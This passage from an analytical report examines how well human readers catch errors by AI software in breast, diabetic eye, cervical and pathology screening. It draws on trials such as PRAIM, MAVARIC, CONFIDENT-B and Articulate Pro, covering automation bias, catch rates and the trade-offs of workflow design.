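Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the comparison group's rate. We would expect a shortfall like this if the tag made them less careful. But the counts are small, and a rough interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.3 to 1.0, so the difference is barely distinguishable from chance.

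Selection could also have produced the gap, since radiologists sometimes preferred their usual software for suspicious cases. A radiologist might have opened a tagged examination in the AI viewer, noticed something odd, and switched to the usual software to examine it and write the report. If the other radiologist also used the usual software, the cancer would count in the comparison group. The switching documented in the study mainly involved untagged examinations, but a few such cases among the tagged ones would be enough to create much of the gap.

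The other counts aren't clear evidence of careless reading either. Radiologists in the AI group sent tagged examinations to consensus about as often as those in the comparison group, and recalled slightly more of the women. If they had simply accepted the tag, both rates should have been lower. But the radiologists who used the AI most may have recalled more women even without it, and this could have hidden a drop.

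The comparison also can't isolate the effect of seeing the tag, because some radiologists in the comparison group had probably seen it in the worklist too. For 59% of all women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The other often read without AI support and could catch a cancer the first had missed.

Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. The means were 39 seconds for tagged examinations and 67 seconds for all the others. The viewer also had a separate list that showed tagged examinations one after another for faster reading. The 14-second difference in medians doesn't measure automation bias, because the study couldn't measure reading times without the AI, and radiologists would presumably read easy mammograms faster even without the tags.

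The PRAIM researchers write that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms, since a radiologist who sees it may be less likely to recall a healthy woman. It could also lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer. Until the study reports interval cancers, nobody can say how many cancers remained among the tagged examinations, or what share of them the 20 represent.

### How far the experiments apply to real screening

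Cancer was present in two-thirds of the cases in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, and in half of those in the studies by Alberdi, Gommers and Pesapane. In European screening the figure is well under 1%, and among PRAIM's tagged examinations in the AI group, radiologists found one cancer in about 7,700. This gap makes the prevalence effect a concern, which the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe raised about the Gommers study, according to Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025). Radiologists in a real session may therefore catch fewer of the AI's misses than the 39% in the experiment. Their unaided performance would probably be lower too, so it is hard to say whether the AI would make a larger or smaller difference.

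The AI was also wrong far more often in the experiments than it would be in a clinic. It gave misleading output in 28 of the 60 cases that Taib and colleagues used. Noticing many errors may make readers more suspicious than they would be of a good system they used every day, so the experiments could understate the problem. But the readers had little experience of working with AI, and practice might teach them which kinds of cancer it tends to miss.

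The experiment's choice of cancers probably exaggerates the loss. Its unaided readers found 71% of the AI's misses, while Norwegian radiologists in routine screening found only 47% of the cancers that Transpara missed. In routine screening, more of the AI's misses are cancers that nobody would have seen, so there are fewer that a distracted or overconfident reader could overlook.

No patient's health depended on these decisions, which could have made them better or worse. A needless recall harms no one in an experiment. The unaided readers recalled 79% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, which they could never do in a clinic. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy on a test set correlated only weakly with their accuracy in practice. Radiologists might be more careful when a woman could be harmed, but a long working day might make them less careful.

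The experiments therefore give good reason to think that a missing mark can lead radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise find, but they don't show how many cancers a screening programme would miss this way. In a rough calculation based on the London data, an English reader would meet about two findable cancers a year that the AI had left unmarked. If the AI lowered the chance of catching each one by 32 percentage points, the reader would miss about two additional cancers every three years, too small a change for any reader to notice from experience.

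A programme can still find more cancers overall, because radiologists may gain more from the AI's correct marks than they lose from its misses. With the same 32-point loss, an AI that misses 35% of cancers must raise detection of the other 65% by 17 points to break even. For an AI that misses 10%, a gain of less than 4 points on the other 90% is enough. This may be why CAD helped so little in American practice, where radiologists had to dismiss nearly all of its marks, while modern AI can improve results even if people rely on it too much.

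If the tag caused the whole gap between the two groups in PRAIM, it prevented about 16 cancer diagnoses, whereas the AI's warnings led to 204. The 204 probably overstates the benefit, but the difference is large. MASAI's results also suggest a net benefit.

A programme that gains in this way depends more on its AI, because its radiologists may be less able to make up for new errors. According to Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced colleagues who are used to an AI performing well might overlook a change after an update to the software or the mammography equipment.

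## Diabetic eye screening: software that grades first, with or without a human behind it

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, causes no symptoms at first but can lead to blindness. Screening programmes photograph the retina so that doctors can treat people before they lose sight. In several countries software now grades the photographs first, and some programmes let it clear people without a human looking at their photographs.

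### Grades and second chances

English clinics use drops to widen the pupils and take two photographs of each eye. Scottish clinics take one, and use drops only if a small pupil spoils the picture. Graders assign a stage of retinopathy (R) and look separately for disease at the macula (M), the part of the retina that provides central vision. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) sets out the English grades, which look like this in simplified form:

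| Grade | What the photograph shows | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No retinopathy | Routine screening |
| R1 | Tiny bulges in the vessels, some leaking | Routine screening |
| R2 | More widespread damage and bleeding | Closer monitoring or hospital |
| R3 | Fragile new vessels, or treated ones that are now stable | Hospital if active, otherwise closer monitoring |
| M1 | Disease at the macula | Closer monitoring or hospital |

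Referable disease means R2, R3 or M1. A grader who calls an R3 eye R0 could cause someone to lose their sight, but calling an R1 eye R0 changes almost nothing, because the person comes back for routine screening either way.

The next routine screen is the second chance to find a missed case. In England, it comes after one year, or after two years for people with two clear results in a row. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening* (2026) also sets a two-year interval for people at low risk. The English guidance *Diabetic eye screening intervals extended for people at lowest risk* reports that a large study found the longer interval safe for low-risk people. However, it doubles the wait after a miss. The second chance also depends on people attending, and about a third of those invited in England in 2020–21, during the pandemic, did not.

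The programmes and studies differ mainly in which photographs people see after the software has graded them.

| Where | Photographs the AI clears | Photographs the AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | Nobody looks | Up to three levels of graders |
| England (proposal) | A grader checks a random 10% | Graders, with arbitration |
| Singapore | Nobody looks | A human grader |
| Thailand (study) | A retina specialist | A retina specialist |
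| Navarre, Spain | A general practitioner | A general practitioner, then an ophthalmologist for referrals |
| United States (autonomous systems) | Nobody looks | Nobody, until the patient sees an eye specialist |

If nobody checks the photographs the software clears, the catch rate for missed disease is necessarily zero. People who review the flagged photographs can only remove false alerts or wrongly dismiss correct ones.

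### Scotland: people see only what the software flags

Scotland introduced its autograder in 2012. It clears about 40% of patients and passes the rest to human graders, according to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom*.

Before the launch, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010), in *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, ran the software on already human-graded photographs of 33,535 patients in Glasgow and Fife. It checked picture quality and searched for microaneurysms (the tiny bulges) and dot-shaped bleeds. It cleared patients if their pictures were good and it found neither, which was the case for 12,185 people, or 36%.

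The human graders had wanted a referral, an early repeat or a further examination for 127 of those people. Seven senior ophthalmologists reviewed the disputed cases, and at least five had to agree for a verdict. They sided with the graders in 37 cases and with the software in 63, and could not settle the other 27. Counting only those 37 cases as misses, the software missed about one in every 330 people it cleared.

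The audit is useful evidence of what might happen if people checked the photographs the software cleared. The graders had not seen the software's results, but if they had made the same decisions when checking its results, they would have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. The audit can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody looked for disease that both the software and the graders had missed.

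The software flagged all 697 patients with the more serious grades of retinopathy outside the macula. It missed 37 other patients, 31 of whom had referable disease at the macula. It may have missed these 31 because their eyes showed fatty deposits but no obvious dots. Fleming and colleagues expected the next screen to pick up some of them, and pointed to another Scottish study in which only 13% of patients with such signs had laser treatment. That is reasonable, but if the same software reads the next photograph, it would again pass a patient who still has deposits and no dots.

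Most of the human work lies on the other side. Of the 21,350 patients the software flagged, 17,346 needed only the usual yearly recall.

A later test shows what people did with the flags. It used 743 images that the Scottish programme had collected for quality assurance, with many difficult cases among them. The UK National Screening Committee gives the counts for the autograder alone and for the programme's final grade:

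| | Autograder alone | Final grade after human grading |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased or ungradable, flagged (583) | 542 | 541 |
| No disease, flagged (160) | 61 | 16 |

The human graders removed 45 more false alarms than they added, and lost one more correct alarm than they gained. This fits the design, which gave them little or no chance to catch the 41 cases the software had missed. These net changes don't show how many of the software's errors the graders caught, and Scotland has not published that rate.

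A newer system could cut graders' work further. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, by Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, tested it on past photographs from 179,944 patients. The system would have left 44% of all screening episodes for people to grade. It flagged 98.5% of the episodes that the programme had graded referable and missed the other 1.5%, which amounted to 348 episodes over 11 years. Under the current Scottish arrangement, no grader would have seen those 348 episodes.

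### England: eight systems and an untested human check

People still grade every photograph in England. In 2024 the national committee received a proposal to replace the first grader with software. Later graders would see everything the software flagged and a random 10% of what it cleared.

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, November 2025) provides the main evidence on which software could do this. The researchers invited the makers of 25 systems to take part and tested the eight whose makers agreed. Each system read the photographs from 201,438 screening visits in North East London, and the researchers compared its results with the programme's final human grade.

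| System | Referable disease flagged | R3 flagged | All visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 32.7% |

The last column shows roughly how much work would be left for human graders. MONA would save the most work but miss nearly one in six visits with referable disease. Most of the cases the eight systems missed were mild retinopathy with signs at the macula. Among 18,887 visits by people with referable disease and good eyesight, each system cleared between 5 and 24 visits that human graders had referred urgently.

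EyeArt missed about 440 of the 24,479 visits with referable disease. If a person had checked a random 10% of visits, they would have reviewed about 44 of those misses. Such a sample can reveal a problem with the software, but it leaves most of the missed cases unreviewed.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did as well as or better than first graders at detecting R2 and R3 disease. Their comparison puts the graders at a disadvantage, because they count any disease flag from the software as a detection, but count a grader's result only if the grader called the disease referable. A first grader who mistakes R3 for R1 still sends the photograph to a second grader, who can correct the grade. First graders recorded some retinopathy in 98.4% of R3 cases, and only three of the eight systems flagged a larger share.

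The comparison is also biased in the graders' favour, as it was in the Danish mammography study. Only 10% of the photographs that first graders called normal got a second reading, so the graders' measured sensitivity is too high and some of the systems' apparent false alarms may be real disease.

The study could not test the human check itself. The UK National Screening Committee found no study that had replaced the first grader with software, kept two further levels of human grading, and compared the final grades with those of an all-human pathway. England therefore has no published figure for what share of AI errors human graders would catch, or how many errors they would introduce. EyeArt flagged 26% of the visits with no retinopathy and NEC flagged 61%, so second graders would spend much of their time on healthy eyes.

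As of May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend automated grading, according to its *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Its evidence review found enough support for a trial within the working service, with the software either replacing the first grader or filtering photographs before a human grades them. The reviewers suggested checking more than 10% of the photographs the software cleared at first, and measuring how the graders' behaviour changes. The committee took comments on the review until 3 August 2026.

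### Singapore and Thailand: what a human grader is worth

Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, modelled the cost of three ways of grading in Singapore, using data from about 39,000 patients. All-human grading cost $77 per patient a year, full automation $66, and AI followed by a human grader $62. Adding the human grader was cheaper than full automation because graders could remove false alarms before they led to specialist appointments.

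Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that the country has since adopted this partly automated arrangement, using a system called SELENA+. In an earlier validation on 14,880 patients by Ting and colleagues (2017), the software behind it had a sensitivity of 90.5% for referable disease. The cost study was a model, so it has no observed counts of the AI errors graders caught or the errors they introduced. Its graders saw only the cases the AI had flagged, so they could not have caught disease it missed.

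*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. Google's software gave an immediate result, which retina specialists then reviewed and could overrule. For vision-threatening disease, the AI had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists.

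The specialists were therefore no better than the AI at clearing healthy people and worse at finding dangerous disease. Among people with that disease, they must have dismissed more of the AI's correct alarms than they caught misses. We can't tell from the sensitivities alone how many of each there were. If the specialists missed 15 cases in 100 and the AI missed nine, they might have caught none of the AI's nine misses and wrongly dismissed six cases it had found, or caught five and dismissed 11.

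Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the software. It rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the clinics were badly lit for photography. Nurses had to refer those patients to a specialist and had no authority to override the software, even when they thought an image was fine. The study did not measure how often nurses caught the software's errors.

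### When graders see the AI's opinion

The best-known experiment on graders is *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Sayres et al., 2019). Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs. They saw some photographs alone, some with the model's predicted grades, and some with the predictions plus a heat map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the model.

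| What the doctors saw | Sensitivity (moderate or worse disease) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph alone | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| With predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| With grades and a heat map | 88.7% | 95.5% |

The predictions helped. Heat maps added little, and in patients without retinopathy the doctors graded less accurately with the grades and heat map than with the photograph alone. Highlighting parts of a healthy eye may make the reader suspect disease. The doctors also took longer with assistance, although the tool is meant to save time. As in the mammography experiments, these averages combine cases the model graded correctly with cases it didn't, so they don't measure how often doctors caught the model's errors.

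Navarre, Spain, has more recently tested a similar arrangement in routine use. Four general practitioners there grade photographs and send suspicious ones to an ophthalmologist. Since July 2020, the practitioners have seen an AI's recommendation before grading. The UK National Screening Committee summarises a comparison of 19,828 patients screened before the change with 22,962 screened after it.

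The doctors nearly always agreed when the AI recommended no referral, with agreement between 0.95 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is complete. When it recommended a referral, agreement ranged from 0.23 for one doctor to 0.87 for another. We would expect competent readers to agree with the AI on the healthy majority, so that agreement isn't evidence of automation bias. The wide range on referrals is harder to explain, and the human check on the software evidently varied greatly from doctor to doctor.

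The doctors sent 13% fewer patients to the ophthalmologist in 2022–23 than in 2018–19, yet the share of all screened patients who had an eye examination rose from 3.1% to 4.7%. This could reflect better selection or a change in the patients, because the study had no comparison group and the pandemic fell between the two periods. The doctors' agreement with the AI also doesn't show who was right, and the results include no catch rate.

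### American clinics with no human reader

The United States has no national eye screening programme, and many people with diabetes never get the yearly examination that doctors recommend. The Food and Drug Administration has cleared three systems that can report a result without a human reader, according to Retinal Physician. The 2018 trial that led to the first authorisation enrolled 900 patients, and the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, who can discover a false alarm, but those with a negative result go home without a human checking it.

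A human reader might have caught some of the disease the software missed, but this is difficult to check, as a programme at Stanford University shows. Of 1,222 patients screened in its first year with AI, 1,042 had no examination at the eye clinic, and most of those had negative results. Researchers could judge the AI on 80 patients. It flagged 21 of the 22 with referable disease and 23 of the 58 without it. Retina specialists who graded photographs from a partly different group of 122 patients found 16 of the 23 with referable disease and raised three false alarms. The UK National Screening Committee rated the study at high risk of bias in every domain it assessed, and the study did not measure how many of the AI's misses a human reader would have caught.

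The advantage of leaving out the human reader is speed. Stanford patients got the AI's result at once, while those whose photographs went to a person waited up to a week. Within 90 days, 35.5% of the patients referred by the AI attended the university's eye clinic, compared with 12.0% under the earlier human system. At those rates, about 31 of every 100 patients with the disease would be examined if the software found 87% of cases, and 12 would be examined if a human reader found every case.

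That calculation probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the two groups came from different periods, one at the height of the pandemic, and some patients went to eye doctors elsewhere. But evidence from Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore also favors the AI. Yearly eye testing there rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the AI than at those that did not. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,745 Johns Hopkins patients, also linked AI screening with more at-risk patients reaching eye care. At least where follow-up is poor, a human check that delays the result can cause more patients to miss care than it helps.

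### Checking a sample in India

A programme that lets software clear people by itself can still have experts grade some of their photographs afterwards. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant and colleagues, 2025) reports such a check on Google's system at 45 sites in southern India. American ophthalmologists graded the photographs of 4,537 patients, a random sample of about 1% of those screened between January 2019 and July 2023.

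For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded a few of these patients too low but still rated their disease serious enough to refer, so none of the severe cases in the sample received an all-clear. But only 146 patients had disease this advanced, so the study could easily have missed a failure that affects one in a hundred such patients.

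Software misses can be identified years sooner in eye screening than in mammography, because experts can look at the same retinal photograph the next day and often see the disease that the software overlooked. This method is imperfect, since the seven Scottish ophthalmologists gave identical grades in only 20 of their 127 disputed cases. The Indian check measured the software's errors, but not how often anyone, including the clinics' own staff, corrected them.

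## Cervical smears and tissue slides: human review in pathology

Reading a cervical smear takes more searching than grading a retinal photograph, because only a few of the many thousands of cells on a slide may be abnormal. In England, staff called cytoscreeners search the slides first.

Laboratories had safeguards against missed cells long before they had software. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) describes the English rules of the time. Staff rechecked every slide that the first screener had called negative, viewing the whole slide in 90 seconds. Guidelines also limited cytoscreeners to five hours at the microscope in any 24, with a complete break at least every two hours.

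### Showing the screener part of the slide

By the time of the report, laboratories could buy two systems that selected the parts of a slide for a person to examine. The ThinPrep Imaging System scans the slide and selects 22 small fields of view. A motorised microscope then moves to each one for the screener to examine. If any field looks abnormal, the screener searches the whole slide; otherwise, the screener can report it as negative without looking at the rest.

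The FocalPoint system shows ten fields and follows the same rule. It ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells and can label up to a quarter of them "no further review", which allows a laboratory to file them as negative without anyone looking at them.

Field-guided reading can therefore miss disease if the software leaves the abnormal cells out of the selected fields, or if the screener does not recognise them when they are included.

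### The MAVARIC trial

MAVARIC compared guided reading with ordinary manual reading in 72,837 women in Greater Manchester, sampled between March 2006 and February 2009. A computer assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading only. The other 48,271 had both a manual and a guided reading, and the worse result determined the woman's care. Manual readers did not know which slides would also get a guided reading. The main outcome was CIN2+, precancerous changes of grade 2 or worse, which doctors confirm in a tissue sample and treat.

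Guided reading identified about 92 women with CIN2+ for every 100 identified by manual reading. The confidence interval for that ratio had an upper limit of 0.95, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Specificity was almost the same for both methods. Guided screeners read 60 to 80% more slides a day, but the cost per case found was nearly identical.

Adding a guided reading to a manual one didn't find more disease either. Doctors diagnosed CIN2+ in 1.5% of the women whose slides had both readings and in 1.6% of those whose slides had only a manual reading.

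Kitchener and colleagues found that in most of the missed cases, the software had selected fields containing the abnormal cells, but the screener did not recognize them as abnormal. In many of these cases, the cells looked only mildly abnormal, which made them easy to dismiss. The screeners generally found guided reading more monotonous than manual reading, although the trial can't show whether boredom caused any of the misses.

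The fully automated part of the process did well. FocalPoint labelled 22% of slides "no further review", and those slides contained 3.1% of the CIN2+ cases, or less than 1% among routine screening samples. The software handled the easiest slides, so its results can't be compared fairly with the screeners', but they do suggest that people added little by reading those slides. In an earlier study by Bulgaresi and colleagues, summarised in the MAVARIC report, staff gave a rapid review to 24,503 slides that a related system had cleared and found 31 with changes suspicious enough for referral, about one in 790.

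Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing guided reading, but thought the "no further review" option deserved more consideration as a way to save staff time. Other studies that read the same slides both ways had conflicting results. Roberts and colleagues found a sensitivity for high-grade disease of 81.1% with the ThinPrep system and 86.8% without it. Biscotti and colleagues, in a manufacturer-sponsored study, found 79.9% with it and 74.1% without it. MAVARIC deserves more weight than either because it was larger, had public funding and used tissue diagnoses as its outcome.

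### Digital cytology in China and the United States

Newer systems scan the slide into a computer and use modern AI to pick out suspicious cells. American regulators have cleared only one of them, Genius, the successor to the ThinPrep system, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* (2026). *Recent advancements in the application of artificial intelligence-based approaches* (2026) reports that laboratories in the United States now use it routinely.

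*Factors Influencing Universal Coverage of AI-Assisted Cervical Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a much larger programme in a Chinese province, which screened about 12.67 million women within three years. Local clinics only have to collect the cells. A laboratory scans the slides and uploads the images, and AI, technicians and pathologists then share the diagnosis. Without the software, a region short of pathologists might not have been able to screen these women, so comparing the software with expert manual reading may understate its value.

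There is less evidence on how well people check such systems. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (2020), a study of 0.7 million Chinese women, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI had called normal. The researchers conclude that most normal slides may not need a human reading. They may be right, but high agreement is expected when nearly everyone is healthy. If the AI cleared 600,000 women and cytologists disagreed about 0.5% of them, the value of the human check would depend on how many of those 3,000 women had disease. The study also found that AI-assisted reading was more sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading, the opposite of MAVARIC's result.

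A randomised comparison at a Chinese hospital shows more clearly what the human adds. *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* (2024) tested an AI alone, cytopathologists alone, and cytopathologists with the AI. The area under the curve for detecting any abnormality was 0.944 for the AI, 0.959 for the cytopathologists and 0.995 for the two together. Compared with the AI alone, the assisted cytopathologists had clearly better specificity but about the same sensitivity, so they mainly removed false alarms, as second readers did in the mammography studies.

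In *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system* (2025), one pathologist read 485 cases both under a microscope and with an AI system. With the AI, the average time per slide fell from 137 to 44 seconds, and the pathologist reported high-grade abnormalities about equally often (53 cases, compared with 48 under the microscope). At those speeds, someone working the English maximum of five hours would go from about 130 slides a day to about 410, so a limit on hours restricts the number of slides less than it once did. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* (2011) warned that automation would require new workload limits. It also expected guided reading to reduce fatigue and improve job satisfaction, but the Manchester screeners did not experience it that way.

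### When AI rereads a pathologist's tissue slides

Most tissue slides are made for diagnosis, from people who already have a lump, a suspicious scan or a known cancer. Disease is therefore far more common than in screening, and readers are less likely to get out of the habit of finding it. If the ordinary pink and purple stain leaves any doubt, the laboratory can also run a check that a mammogram doesn't allow, an antibody stain (immunohistochemistry) that colours particular kinds of cells and makes small tumours much easier to see.

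In one arrangement, the pathologist diagnoses the case first and the AI then checks for anything missed. A laboratory of Maccabi Healthcare Services in Israel has used AI this way for breast biopsies since December 2019. Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, report on 5,954 cases from the first half of 2020 to June 2021. The system flagged possible invasive cancer in 272 cases that pathologists had called benign and 81 they had called in situ or atypical. It also flagged possible in situ disease in 237 benign cases.

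Pathologists reviewed the alerts and found that three-quarters needed no change to the diagnosis. Most of these false alarms came from harmless changes that resemble cancer, such as dead fat tissue. For the other quarter, the pathologists ordered more sections or stains, and some alerts revealed cancers the first pathologist had missed. The AI's reported sensitivity for invasive cancer was 98%, but this was measured against the laboratory's final report, so a cancer that both the pathologist and the AI missed would count as a correct all-clear. Ibex, which makes the software, employed some of the researchers.

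*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes a phase of the Articulate Pro study with 386 cases at two English hospitals. Pathologists locked in a report before seeing the results from Paige Prostate, an AI that detects and grades tumours. If the report and the AI's results differed by more than the protocol allowed, another pathologist gave an opinion.

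The final report differed from the original in 21 cases (5.4%), and the change could have affected treatment in five of them (1.3% of all cases). One man's diagnosis changed from benign to a small, low-grade cancer, and another's from benign to a suspicious finding that called for monitoring. In the other 19 cases, the grade of a known cancer changed. The protocol sent 142 cases to a second pathologist, or about 28 extra reviews for each change that could have affected treatment.

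The AI may not fully account for these changes. The final grade matched the AI's in only nine of the 19 grade changes. In two others, the AI's grade was higher than the first pathologist's, and the final grade was lower than both. In these cases the AI's main contribution was to prompt a second human opinion. The study had no comparison group in which a second pathologist reviewed a similar number of cases without AI, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI.

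The case of the man whose diagnosis changed from benign to cancer also shows that an AI second reader can influence the first reading. The pathologist noticed the tiny suspicious spot, favoured a benign diagnosis and considered ordering an antibody stain, but waited to see whether the AI would flag the spot because it would look next. Browning and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say of such a case that a person missed the cancer and AI found it.

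An AI alert can also change a pathologist's diagnosis without anyone knowing whether the change was right. *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* (2021) simulated a second reading of slides that pathologists had called benign. The AI flagged 34 slides but found no missed cancers. Two reviewers looked again at images they had already judged, this time knowing that the AI had flagged them. In about half of the images, at least one reviewer changed the diagnosis from benign to atypical. The AI may have drawn attention to something subtle, or knowing about the flag may have made normal glands look abnormal.

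### When AI marks the slide first

Two trials at University Medical Center Utrecht tested the reverse order, in which the pathologist sees the AI's marks from the start. One of them, CONFIDENT-B, used sentinel lymph nodes from people with breast cancer. These are the first nodes that fluid from the tumour reaches, and pathologists examine them to find out whether the cancer has spread. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 specimens read with AI and 90 read without it, with the trial switching between the two methods every two weeks.

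If a pathologist found no cancer on the ordinary slides, the laboratory applied antibody stains, so the researchers could discover most misses within days. The table shows what the pathologists and the AI found before those stains.

| Size of the cancer deposit | Pathologist without AI | Pathologist with AI | AI alone, same specimens as the assisted pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm or more | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
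| Micrometastasis (over 0.2 mm but under 2 mm) | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

The assisted pathologists did better with small deposits, although the numbers are too low to rule out chance. But they reported only 15 of the 25 deposits in their specimens, and the AI had marked 18, so they must have overlooked or dismissed at least three correct marks. One of these deposits was a micrometastasis, which is large enough to affect treatment. The AI had outlined it in the colours for low and intermediate suspicion.

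Low-suspicion marks were easy to disregard because there were so many. The software drew about ten false marks on an average slide, mostly around blood vessels, immune cells and other normal structures. In 27 timed readings, pathologists took 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, even though the specimens read with AI had more slides. That is about 19 seconds a slide with AI and 49 without, so pathologists using AI had little time to consider each mark.

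The other micrometastasis that an assisted pathologist missed lay in tissue that surgical heat had damaged. The AI missed it too, and only the antibody stain revealed it. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues continued to require this stain for every specimen that looked negative, so the trial shows that AI assistance is safe with that backup, but not that a laboratory could skip the stain.

CONFIDENT-P repeated the approach with prostate biopsies from 82 men. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, found that AI nearly halved the use of antibody stains per cancer detected. AI did not save reading time, with a median of 139 seconds per slide with it and 112 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

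In the final phase of Articulate Pro, pathologists could consult the AI whenever they liked. The average time from a biopsy's arrival to the report fell by 30 hours at one hospital but did not clearly change at the other two. At all three, pathologists ordered antibody stains for fewer patients, with a drop from 39% to 24% at the largest site. When surveyed, they ranked the AI's support for a benign diagnosis as its most useful function. An AI miss would also do the most damage in these cases, because a reassured pathologist may skip the stain that would have exposed it. Browning and colleagues advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue on the slide.

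### Right answers that became wrong

None of these clinical studies gave pathologists wrong advice on purpose. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an online experiment that used a real AI that made many mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each image. They judged 20 images alone, then the same 20 at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second time limit.

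The estimate matters because some genetic tests of a tumour work only if enough of the cells are cancerous. The researchers used a threshold of 25% and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. These switches corrected a wrong first estimate in 29 cases and made a correct one wrong in 38.

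Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 correct judgements overturned by wrong AI advice divided by all 560 assisted estimates. Those estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the chance that wrong advice will overturn a correct judgement must be higher. For example, if the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the images, and the experts had first judged 80% of those correctly, there would have been 112 chances to mislead an expert, and 38 is about a third of them.

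Some of the 38, and some of the 29 corrections, might have happened without the AI. People who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and if the first estimate is near 25%, the second can easily fall on the opposite side of that threshold. The experiment had no group that made both estimates unaided, so it can't separate this ordinary variation from the AI's influence.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in each condition. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under pressure and 19 without it, but with so few cases chance could explain the difference. There is better evidence that experts relied on the AI more under pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The pressure came from a ten-second countdown, which is unlike the pressure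 of a long day with too many slides.

Moving partway towards a second opinion is often sensible, and here it made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with AI. An AI can therefore improve the average estimate even when most of the threshold decisions it changes become wrong.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a pathologist's confidence is a poor sign that human review is working. In CONFIDENT-P, pathologists reported high or very high confidence in 80% of diagnoses with AI and 56% without it.

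## Arranging what the reader sees, and when

The pathologists in CONFIDENT-B saw the AI's marks from the start, while those in an earlier phase of Articulate Pro had to lock in a report before seeing the AI's output. A screening programme also has to decide when the AI's output appears, what it displays, how readily the AI raises an alarm, and what readers learn about its mistakes.

### Before or after the reader commits

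Software can show its output with the image, on request, or only after the reader has recorded a judgement. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared these options in laboratory search tasks. People missed fewer cancers when they searched the mammogram before seeing the software's marks than when the marks appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, few did. Another weakness of showing marks on request is that a reader who has overlooked a cancer has no reason to suspect a problem and ask for help.

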